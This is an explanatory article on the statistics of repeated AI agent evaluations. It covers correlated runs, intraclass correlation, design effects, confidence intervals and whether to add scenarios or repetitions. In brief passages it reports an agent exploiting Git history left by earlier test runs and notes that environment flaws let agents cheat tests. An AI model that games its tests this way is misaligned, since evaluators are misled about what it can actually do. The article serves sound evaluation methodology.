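# Correlated results in repeated agent test runs, and the choice between more scenarios and more repetitions

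## What does an agent's success rate describe?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model picks an action, such as searching a folder or editing a file, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. To learn how well an agent does some kind of work, testers put it into prepared situations, often several times each, and report its success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Attempts at the same situation tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand attempts at twenty situations can give far less information than a thousand independent attempts would. How much less depends on the agent, the situations, and what the success rate is meant to describe, which testers often leave unstated.

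A scenario is one test situation. It consists of a task, an environment (the files, tools and accounts the agent can reach) and a set of instructions, all of which testers can restore to the same starting state. A run is one complete attempt at a scenario. A scorer is the program, model or person that turns a finished run into a score, which in the simplest case is success or failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say at the end of the conversation that it has booked a flight, but the scorer looks for the reservation in the database. The guide also points out that a test measures the model and the software around it together, so the same model in different software counts as a different agent for testing purposes.

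Terms differ from paper to paper. Anthropic calls a scenario a "task", a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "scenario" for a whole setting, such as a retailer's set of tools, and "instance" for a single task within it.

### Why the same agent passes and then fails

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory two runs from the same start match word for word.

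An agent's score can change when the same tasks are run again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two kinds of agent software at two temperatures. Each combination ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten passes was used, and some variation remained at temperature 0. The paper attributes this remaining variation to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, differences in hardware and the way servers batch requests.

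In one of their cases, two runs of the same model at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django, shared their first 93 tokens. At token 94, the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it then looked only in the file where it assumed the class was, and put its patch in a place that broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so a small early difference can grow into a different strategy.

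The environment also adds randomness, since tools respond at varying speeds and some tests use a second language model to play the customer. Scores on a single scenario can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

It therefore makes sense to give each scenario i a success probability, p_i, which is the share of runs that would succeed if testers could run the scenario without limit. Milletarì and Kundu stress that p_i depends on the agent and the scorer as much as on the scenario, since another agent may succeed more often at the same task. Testers can't observe p_i directly, so they have to estimate it from a handful of successes and failures.

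### Six scenarios, thirty runs

Suppose a tester gives an agent six scenarios and runs each of them five times, with these (invented) results.

| Scenario | Successes in 5 runs | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% |
| B | 5 | 100% |
| C | 4 | 80% |
| D | 2 | 40% |
| E | 1 | 20% |
| F | 0 | 0% |
| All | 17 of 30 | 56.7% |

Real tests can show a similar pattern. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one pass in five repeats, but only 12 of those had a pass every time.

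The mean of the table is 56.7%, whether one averages the 30 runs or the six observed rates, because every scenario has the same number of runs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. When each run either succeeds or fails, with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The table shows both between-scenario variance, since the observed rates range from 0% to 100%, and within-scenario variance, since the agent succeeded in some runs of C, D and E and failed in others.

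If the tester did the whole test again, the mean would probably not come out at exactly 56.7%. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. A 95% confidence interval usually runs about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the method behind it should catch the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. (With as few as five runs or six scenarios these are rough figures.)

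Two results are independent when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Tosses of a coin are independent for anyone who knows the coin's bias. In the 30 runs, a tester who knows nothing about scenario F and sees its first run fail should think the second more likely to fail, because the failure is evidence about F. A tester who already knew F's success probability would learn nothing about the second run from the first. So whether runs of one scenario count as independent depends on whether the analysis treats the scenarios as fixed or as chosen at random.

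The easy calculation ignores all this and treats the table's 30 results as tosses of one coin. The standard error is then √(0.567 × 0.433 / 30), or 9.0 percentage points, and the interval runs from 39% to 74%. That interval is wrong for any question a tester is likely to ask.

### One scenario, a fixed set, or a population

The standard error describes how much the result would change if the tester repeated the test, but this definition doesn't specify what repeating the test means. It could mean five more runs of scenario D, 30 more runs of the same six scenarios, or 30 runs of six new ones.

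| What the rate is about | What changes in a repeat of the test | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario D alone | The luck of D's five runs | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| These six scenarios, as a fixed set | The luck of all 30 runs | 56.7% | 44% to 69% |
| A target population of similar situations | The luck of the runs and the choice of scenarios | 56.7% | 22% to 91% |

Only scenario D's own five runs directly measure its success rate, and five runs give a very imprecise estimate. The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard formula for proportions that keeps some width even when every run has the same result. The agent succeeded in all five runs of scenario A, for example, but the interval still extends from 57% to 100%. Someone who cares about one particular situation, such as whether an agent will delete a production database when given an instruction that might lead it to do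 so, needs the rate for that scenario rather than the overall 56.7%.

If the success rate describes only these six scenarios, the only source of error is run-to-run luck. Differences between scenarios add no error because the next test will include the same ones, including F, which is hard for this agent, and A, which is easy. An unbiased estimate of each scenario's variance is 5/4 times the observed p(1 − p), which gives 0, 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0. Dividing the average, 0.117, by the 30 runs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.2 points. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends this reading for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems.

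To estimate the success rate for a target population, the tester has to allow for having picked these six scenarios rather than others. The simplest way is to treat each scenario's observed rate as one data point. The six rates have a standard deviation of 0.427, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 17.4 points, nearly three times the fixed-set figure. With only six data points, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would still understate the uncertainty. A statistician would use 2.57 instead, which gives an interval from 12% to past 100%.

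The 9.0 points from the coin-toss calculation are too wide for the fixed set and too narrow for the population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern when they ran 16 models five times per prompt on 99 programming problems. The pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2026 announcement *New Report*, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the population "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

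Much of the disagreement about how many runs are enough comes from not saying which of these is being estimated. Bjarnason and colleagues urge testers to repeat runs. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with reasonable reliability takes about nine passes over the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Zhou and colleagues see much less value in repetition. On their problems, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, so after a short pilot they would spend the money on new problems.

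The two recommendations seem opposed because their calculations have different targets. Bjarnason and colleagues use the spread of scores across repeats of the same 500 tasks, so their calculation doesn't account for the choice of tasks. The limit that Zhou and colleagues put on repetition concerns new problems. With a thousand runs of each of the six scenarios, the fixed-set standard error would drop from 6.2 points to about 0.4, but the population standard error would drop only from 17.4 to about 16.3, because the tester would still have seen only six scenarios.

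### Miller's imagined population

Most benchmarks are lists of questions with no specified population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection, a "super-population". The score on question i is then p_i plus a random part that averages to zero over many answers. The variance of a single score is the variance of the p_i across the larger collection plus the average variance of the random part. The quantity of interest is mu, the mean success rate over the whole collection. The standard error of the observed mean is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is the calculation that gave 17.4 points above. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were independent draws from the collection.

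Treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population lets an evaluator draw conclusions about an agent's skill, not only about its results on those questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this population a "question universe" and distinguishes skill from luck in which questions were chosen. The conclusions should generally hold on a new benchmark with the same mix of difficulties.

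Few well-known benchmarks seem to have begun with a random draw of scenarios, though the examples here are not a survey. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on the LeetCode website (one later dropped out of the analysis), and they concede that this is a census of one window of time, not a random sample. *MARC* (2026), a paper on generating code for jointed 3D objects, reports intervals for its scores but warns that they do not turn a curated test set into a random sample. Anthropic's guide advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, and to aim tests of new capabilities at work the agent still struggles with. That is sensible advice for improving a product, but a team that follows it chooses scenarios because the agent does badly on them, so the measured success rate will probably be lower than the one users experience.

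*Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011), a paper on the use of publication records to judge researchers, goes further. It argues that the definition of a super-population is circular, because the super-population is simply whatever population the data would have come from if they had been a random sample. On this view, such populations are "imaginary with no empirical existence", and an inference to one tells us nothing about the world.

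The charge of circularity seems fair against the phrase "all possible questions". It is weaker when the tester can name the population and explain how the scenarios were drawn from it, for instance by random selection from last quarter's support requests. Dropping the assumption of a random draw does not remove the need for it. Hardly anyone deploys an agent on the benchmark itself, so readers will generalise from the score with or without an error bar. Milletarì and Kundu seem right to treat the random draw as a modelling assumption that a benchmark may or may not meet, and to add that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

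Using the fixed-set interval for a claim about new situations is a worse mistake than using the population interval for a claim about the fixed set, because it makes the tester overconfident rather than too cautious. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) notes more generally that variance estimates from the super-population view often serve as cautious estimates for a finite population. In the six-scenario table, either mistake misstates the uncertainty by a factor of nearly three. Even the wider population interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. If the tester picked the scenarios because they were hard, easy to score, or readily available, that choice adds error whose size can't be calculated from the 30 runs.

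## Why do repeated runs of one scenario give similar results?

Repeated runs of one scenario tend to agree because they share its success probability, p_i. As with scenario F above, the runs are independent if the tester knows p_i, but correlated otherwise. The strength of the correlation depends on how much p_i varies between scenarios.

### A bag of unequal coins

Suppose a bag holds a large number of identical-looking coins. Half land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If someone draws a coin and tosses it twice, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably one of the 90% coins, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 82%. The chance rises because the first toss is evidence about which kind of coin was drawn, not because it changed the coin. If the second toss used a fresh coin from the bag, the chance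 of heads would be 50%.

Covariance measures how much two results vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If heads scores 1 and tails 0, the product is 1 only when both tosses land heads. This happens 81% of the time with one sort of coin and 1% with the other, or 41% overall. Two unrelated tosses would both land heads 25% of the time, so the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The variance of the coins' probabilities of heads is also 0.16, since each probability is 0.4 from the mean of 0.5.

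The two numbers always match. For two runs of a randomly drawn scenario i:

1. With the scenario fixed, the runs are independent, so both succeed with probability p_i × p_i.
2. Averaged over the scenarios that the tester might have drawn, the probability that both succeed is the mean of p_i².
3. Each run on its own succeeds with probability mu, the mean of the p_i, so the product of the averages is mu².
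4. The covariance is therefore the mean of p_i² minus mu², and that is the definition of the variance of p_i.

In symbols, Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p_i²] − mu² = Var(p_i), where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two scores and E means the average over scenarios. Dividing by mu(1 − mu), the variance of a single run, gives the intraclass correlation, which is 0.64 for the coins. If every scenario had a success probability of exactly 50%, the outcome of each run would be uncertain but the correlation would be zero, because the tester would learn nothing new about the scenario from an early success.

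Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, assume only that the order of the attempts carries no information, so any reordering of the same successes and failures is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and it is enough to justify the coin picture if the sequence of attempts could continue forever. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that the results then behave exactly as if someone had drawn a hidden success rate and repeatedly tossed a coin with that rate. The correlation between attempts can't be negative in that case, because their covariance equals the variance of the hidden rate.

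Coding agents show the pattern clearly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, then estimated how often an agent would succeed in all of five runs and how often in at least one of five. If every task had the same success probability, both figures could be calculated from the mean success rate alone. The table compares the calculated figures with the estimates from the runs for two models, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, each in different agent software.

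| Agent | Mean success rate | All five succeed, if tasks were equal | All five succeed, measured | At least one succeeds, if tasks were equal | At least one succeeds, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 52.9% |

Five runs of Devstral-2 would thus all succeed on about half of the tasks and all fail on about a quarter.

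### Dependence that remains when p_i is known

Differences in difficulty between scenarios would produce these figures, but so would a server that stored its first answer and returned it four more times, so we can't tell from the figures why the runs agree. With such a server, the runs depend on one another even if we know p_i, and five runs give no more information than one.

Stored (cached) replies are the most extreme example of one run affecting another. A more ordinary one is an environment that testers fail to clean between runs. The software company Red Hat reports that Anthropic found its model Claude exploiting the Git history (the record of past changes to a set of files) left behind by earlier runs. An agent that can read what was tried in earlier runs has a different chance of success from the first agent. The order of the runs then matters, so de Finetti's theorem no longer applies.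 An agent with a memory that persists between runs would cause the same problem.

Runs made around the same time can also be affected by the same infrastructure problems. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent works. Most of these errors had little to do with the model's ability. The system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. This observation is anecdotal and they haven't measured the effect, but it could plausibly make all the runs in one batch do badly.

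Permanent faults, by contrast, change p_i itself, since p_i depends on the environment and the scorer as well as on the agent. The runs are still independent once p_i is known, but p_i no longer measures what the tester wanted to know, and more repeats won't fix that. Anthropic's guide to agent tests describes tasks in Terminal-Bench that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer looked in one particular place. An agent could do the work correctly and fail every time, which would make p_i zero or close to it. According to the guide, a task that a capable model fails in every one of many runs is probably broken. Faults can also raise p_i. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that errors in an environment sometimes let agents cheat the test.

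It can be hard to tell whether a low p_i reflects a fault or a fair difficulty. On one Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so p_i is higher for them. Anthropic found that removing the limits altogether raised the overall success rate by 6 percentage points, partly because fewer containers crashed and agents could try approaches that need more memory.

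The distinction between shared difficulty and true dependence affects which error bars a tester can trust. Shared difficulty widens the interval for a target population, but the interval for a fixed set of scenarios stays valid. True dependence makes both unreliable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an agent succeeds at a scenario 80% of the time on good days and 20% on bad days, and that good and bad days are equally common. Its overall success probability is 50%. The coin-toss formula gives five runs a standard error of 22 points, but if all five take place on one day, the true standard error is 35 points. Even with a thousand runs on one day, it would be 30 points, although the formula would give 1.6. If the five runs take place on five different days, the formula's 22 points is correct, because each run has an independent chance of falling on a good day.

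The remedy for true dependence between runs is to clean the environment and spread the runs over time, rather than to add more runs. Red Hat recommends a completely clean environment for every run, and Anthropic suggests running public coding tests at several times and on several days. Better-chosen resource limits also help. Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for their tasks in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

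### Five sessions of mathematics

Bay and Yearick split the correlation between two runs of the same problem into two parts. One part, rho_b, comes from differences in difficulty between problems. The other, rho_w, is the correlation that remains between runs in the same session once the problem's long-run success rate is known. The total is rho = rho_b + (1 − rho_b) × rho_w, so rho_w applies only to the share of the variance that difficulty doesn't explain.

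To measure rho_w, Bay and Yearick used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. If sessions mattered, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance can explain over 256 attempts. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, they found almost none left, and estimated rho_w at 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. With rho_b at 0.402, the formula gives a total correlation of 0.402, close to the 0.401 they measured directly.

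For a problem that the model solves half the time, a rho_w of 0.0007 means that the underlying success rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. By comparison, chance alone gives the success rate measured over 256 attempts a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and the success rates of different problems have a standard deviation of roughly 28 points. The interval for rho_w excludes zero, so there may be a real session effect, but it is very small compared with the differences between problems.

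That is good evidence for this model on these problems, but much weaker evidence about agents. The model had no tools, so an attempt could not leave files behind for the next one or be slowed by an outside service. Bay and Yearick also call the sessions "seeds", which suggests that the sessions differed mainly in the starting value of the random number generator, and not in the day or the state of the servers. If so, the test mostly confirms that separate random draws are independent. Bay and Yearick used a single temperature, 0.8, and their analysis assumes that the scorer is accurate.

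The KTH figures allow a rough check on agents that do use tools. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the spread of an agent's scores across passes over the benchmark depends only on the average within-scenario variance, p_i(1 − p_i). The share of tasks with mixed results over five runs gives a range for that average. For Devstral-2, the share is 76.2% − 49.1% = 27.1%, which puts the average between 0.054 and 0.072, and the standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points over the ten passes. For DeepSWE-preview, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the measured value was 1.5. A standard deviation estimated from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter either way, so both agents' results are reasonably consistent with independent runs.

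This makes it unlikely that conditions on a given day raised or lowered the results of a whole pass by much. The check could still miss a disturbance that affected only a few tasks at a time, and it covered agents repairing code, not agents working with live websites or business services that other people were using. The obvious test for agents using live services is to repeat the same scenarios in several sessions on different days and see whether runs within a session agree more than runs across sessions. Without such a test, it seems safer to assume that some dependence exists.

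### Early divergence, similar outcomes

Two runs of the same scenario can have the same result but very little else in common. For each pair of runs, Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token at which the two records differed. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, the median was the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. At temperature 0, it was still only the 56th. For Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model from which DeepSWE-preview derives, the median was the ninth token at temperature 1.0 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Across the models they plotted, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run.

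For Devstral-2, the final scores of five runs would all match on nearly three-quarters of the tasks, so most differences in wording between runs evidently don't change the result. There may be many ways to fix a simple bug, and an agent that can't understand the bug will fail however it begins. The tasks with mixed results are of intermediate difficulty, where an early choice, such as which folder to search, can decide the outcome.

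Results from *SaaS-Bench*, which tests agents on business software, suggest the same. A model's scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over repeated runs, even though the testers reset the task to an identical starting state before each run. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involve several applications and least on simple tasks in a single application. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to longer tasks containing more decisions, and so more chances for an early difference to compound. The paper also rules out randomness in the environment because of the reset. That goes a little too far, because a reset removes anything that earlier runs left behind, but a web page can still load slowly in one run and quickly in another.

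Chance differences on single tasks largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored between 28.8% and 32.4% over its ten passes at temperature 1.0, and Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym between 21.4% and 26.4% at temperature 0.6. Bjarnason and colleagues argue that a two- or three-point improvement on a single pass may therefore be luck. They expect longer tasks to vary more but haven't tested this, and both of their agents worked from the full record of the run. Many commercial agents summarise their earlier steps to save space, which could add more variation.

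### What happens when testers turn the temperature down

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to stop random draws from making runs differ. Doing so may only move the variance from within scenarios to between them, where repeated runs can't reduce it.

His example is a set of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the probability of a correct answer, p_i, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it considers more probable, which rounds each p_i to 0 or 1. A 60% chance of a correct answer becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%.

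| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-scenario variance | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Average within-scenario variance | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total variance of one answer | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Correlation between two answers to one question | 1/3 | 1 |

With one answer to each of 100 questions, the standard error for the wider population of questions is 5 points at either temperature. Repeating the questions can reduce it towards 2.9 points at temperature 1, but not at temperature 0, where every repeat gives the same answer. For a fixed set of questions, temperature 0 would remove the sampling error, but the score would then describe the model at a setting that people may not use.

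Rounding can also shift the mean. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1. Rounding them raises the mean score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the between-scenario variance about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly. DeepSWE-preview's success rate in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at temperature 0, whereas Devstral-2's hardly changed. An agent chooses thousands of tokens in a run, and always choosing the most probable one doesn't necessarily lead to the most probable outcome. Runs at temperature 0 also still differed from one another. In R2E-Gym, the share of tasks Devstral-2 solved at least once in five runs was 24.9 percentage points higher than the share it solved in a single run. The pass-to-pass standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and software and fell in none, though with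 ten passes each, some of that rise could be chance.

For single-token answers, Miller has a better way to remove the within-scenario variance. He reads the probability of the correct token directly from the model, which gives p_i without sampling. This doesn't work for an agent, because the score depends on a long chain of actions and replies, so he recommends leaving the temperature alone and averaging over repeated runs.

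## How much information does each repeated run add?

For results that are either success or failure, the intraclass correlation is

rho = Var(p_i) / [mu(1 − mu)].

The numerator, Var(p_i), is the between-scenario variance. The denominator, mu(1 − mu), is the total variance of one run of a randomly drawn scenario, which is the between-scenario variance plus the average within-scenario variance. The within-scenario average is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), or mu minus the mean of p_i². Since the mean of p_i² is mu² + Var(p_i), this average equals mu(1 − mu) − Var(p_i), and adding Var(p_i) gives mu(1 − mu). So rho, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, is also the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios.

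If all scenarios are equally hard for the agent, rho is 0, and a second run of an old scenario adds as much information as a first run of a new one. If the agent always passes some scenarios and always fails the rest, rho is 1, and repeating a scenario adds no information.

We can't tell from a rho of 0 or 1 whether an agent is any good. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every scenario has a rho of 0. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency and label values below 0.50 "poor reliability". This works for comparing two agents with the same mean success rate, mu, because the average within-scenario variance is (1 − rho) × mu(1 − mu), but it can mislead when the means differ. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools, GPT-4o had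 a success rate of 6.6% and a correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues read the higher correlation as better consistency. But their figures imply a within-scenario variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o, which failed almost everything almost every time, and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more.

### From one pair of runs to the whole test

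The variance of the overall mean follows from three facts. Every run has variance mu(1 − mu). Two runs of the same scenario have covariance rho × mu(1 − mu). Runs of different scenarios have no covariance, provided that the tester drew the scenarios independently. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, start from the same model for people interviewed in clusters. Writing v for mu(1 − mu):

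1. Take the number of successes in r runs of one scenario. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are r variances of v and r(r − 1) pairs with covariance rho × v, which makes rv[1 + (r − 1) rho].
2. Add up the successes over n scenarios. There is no covariance between scenarios, so the variances simply add, giving nrv[1 + (r − 1) rho].
3. Divide the total by nr to get the mean success rate. Dividing a quantity by nr divides its variance by (nr)².

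The result is

Var(mean) = mu(1 − mu) [1 + (r − 1) rho] / (nr).

With nr independent runs, the variance would be mu(1 − mu)/(nr). Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (r − 1) rho, which is called the design effect. The name comes from survey sampling, where interviewers often visit several people in one place and neighbours tend to give similar answers. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965 for the ratio of an estimate's variance under the actual sampling plan to its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. Pairs of runs needn't all be equally correlated, since the derivation in Kish (1975), *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, uses only their average correlation.

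The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, or nr/[1 + (r − 1) rho]. In the six-scenario test above, the standard error was 17.4 points for the population and 9.0 points under the coin-toss calculation. The ratio of the two, squared, is about 3.7, so the 30 runs gave about as much information as eight independent ones.

The formula also fits real data well. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, the median correlation across models was 0.744. With five runs per problem, the formula predicts that the correct interval for new problems is 1.99 times as wide as the coin-toss interval, close to the factor of about two that they measured. At that correlation, 495 runs of a model give as much information as about 125 independent runs.

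Crashed runs or a changed plan can leave some scenarios with more runs than others. If all runs are pooled to compute the mean, r in the design effect must then be an average weighted toward scenarios with many runs (the sum of the squared run counts divided by their sum). Suppose five scenarios have 18 runs each and five have two. The plain average is ten, but the weighted average is 16.4. With a rho of 0.5, the 100 runs carry as much information as about 11 independent runs, compared with 18 if every scenario had ten. Averaging the ten scenario rates instead of the 100 runs raises the effective size to nearly 16.

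### A ceiling on repetition

The variance can also be written as mu(1 − mu) × [rho/n + (1 − rho)/(nr)]. More runs per scenario shrink (1 − rho)/(nr) towards zero but don't change rho/n. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed n/rho, or 1/rho independent runs per scenario, however many runs the tester adds.

| Runs of each scenario | Worth per scenario, rho = 0.1 | Worth per scenario, rho = 0.5 | Worth per scenario, rho = 0.9 |
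|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

The second run adds (1 − rho)/(1 + rho) of an independent run, which is a third when rho is 0.5. Bay and Yearick show that a scenario reaches half its ceiling after (1 − rho)/rho runs, which is nine runs when rho is 0.1 and one run when rho is 0.5. At a rho of 0.1, a thousand draws carry as much information as about ten independent ones, but the first ten draws carry only as much as 5.3, because they are correlated too. Bay and Yearick's statement that a thousand draws carry roughly the information of the first ten is therefore not quite right.

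Repetition can still be worthwhile when the correlation is low. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that an agent itself writes to, used 36 facts from Wikidata with ten runs each and found a correlation of 0.077. The design effect was 1.69, so the 360 runs were worth about 213 independent ones. Even this mild clustering raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164 for one intended comparison. The design effect also grows with the number of runs per fact, so a low value from a test with few runs per fact doesn't carry over to a test with many more. At 100 runs per fact, the same correlation would give a design effect of 8.6.

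Suppose a tester can do 1,000 runs, mu is 0.5, and rho is 0.5. Mu and rho would have roughly these values if the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on half of the scenarios and about 15% of the time on the other half.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | Ceiling on effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 11.2 points | 20 |
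| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.7 points | 200 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 | 1.9 points | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2,000 |

All four plans use the same number of runs, but the standard error with ten scenarios is seven times as large as with 1,000. More runs would hardly help the tester who has only ten scenarios. Going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 would raise the effective size from 19.8 to 19.98. Writing ten more scenarios and keeping the total at 1,000 runs would raise it to 39. (New scenarios usually cost more than new runs, so the last row isn't automatically the best plan.)

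### Dividing by the square root of all the runs

When the success rate is meant to describe a population, a common mistake is to treat every run as an independent coin toss and calculate the standard error as √[mu(1 − mu)/(nr)]. This formula gives 1.6 points for every row of the table above. That is correct for 1,000 scenarios with one run each, but for ten scenarios with 100 runs each it is too small by a factor of 7.1, the square root of the design effect.

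Miller calls the pooled standard error "inconsistent", meaning it doesn't settle on the right value as data accumulate. Extra repeats make this worse, because the pooled figure keeps shrinking towards zero while the true standard error levels off at √[mu(1 − mu) × rho/n].

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a change has damaged a model, describes the extreme case, in which every rerun gives exactly the same results. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the original model alone is right on 12 questions and the changed model alone is right on six. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the evidence of damage is weak. Ten identical runs give no more information than one, but pooling them turns the counts into 120 and 60, and a test that treats the results as independent puts the probability at about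 one in 100,000. Evaluators are probably most tempted to pool runs on small benchmarks, since they repeat those most. In autumn 2025, according to the same paper, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times but MMLU Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once.

At temperature 0, repeated runs can come close to perfect correlation (a rho of 1). In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave most of their models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, 30 times each. They calculate that treating a model's 6,750 answers as independent would understate the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5. With a rho of 1, the factor would be the square root of 30, which is roughly the same, so the 29 answers after the first for each scenario added almost no information. They therefore analyse one proportion per scenario.

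Repeated ratings from a language model used as a scorer are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one dataset, depending on the model and prompt. The correlation was measured among items with the same true answer, so it came from some items being easier to misjudge than others. Scoring one finished run ten times with the same model is therefore a poor substitute for getting a second score from a different source.

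Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend the pooled formula for the standard error of an agent's mean success rate. They say that even five repeats make estimates substantially more stable. Later in the paper, however, they correctly split the variance into between-task and within-task parts and warn against pooling individual runs.

Their results tables evidently don't use the pooled formula. GPT-5 with web search answered 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, 64 times each, with a success rate of 77.3%. The pooled formula would give a margin of about 1.5 points either side, but the table gives 8.5, which is the result of treating the 50 question means as the data. Most of the other intervals match the same calculation, and the few that don't are still more than four times as wide as the pooled formula would make them. The reported intervals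 therefore look broadly sound, but readers who copy the pooled formula would get intervals that are too narrow.

In the same example, the later repeats added little. With the reported correlation of 0.496, GPT-5's 3,200 runs, 64 per question, were worth about 99 independent ones. Eight runs per question, or 400 in all, would have been worth about 89. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 partly to see how many repeats it takes to measure the correlation itself.

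### Where the ceiling does not apply

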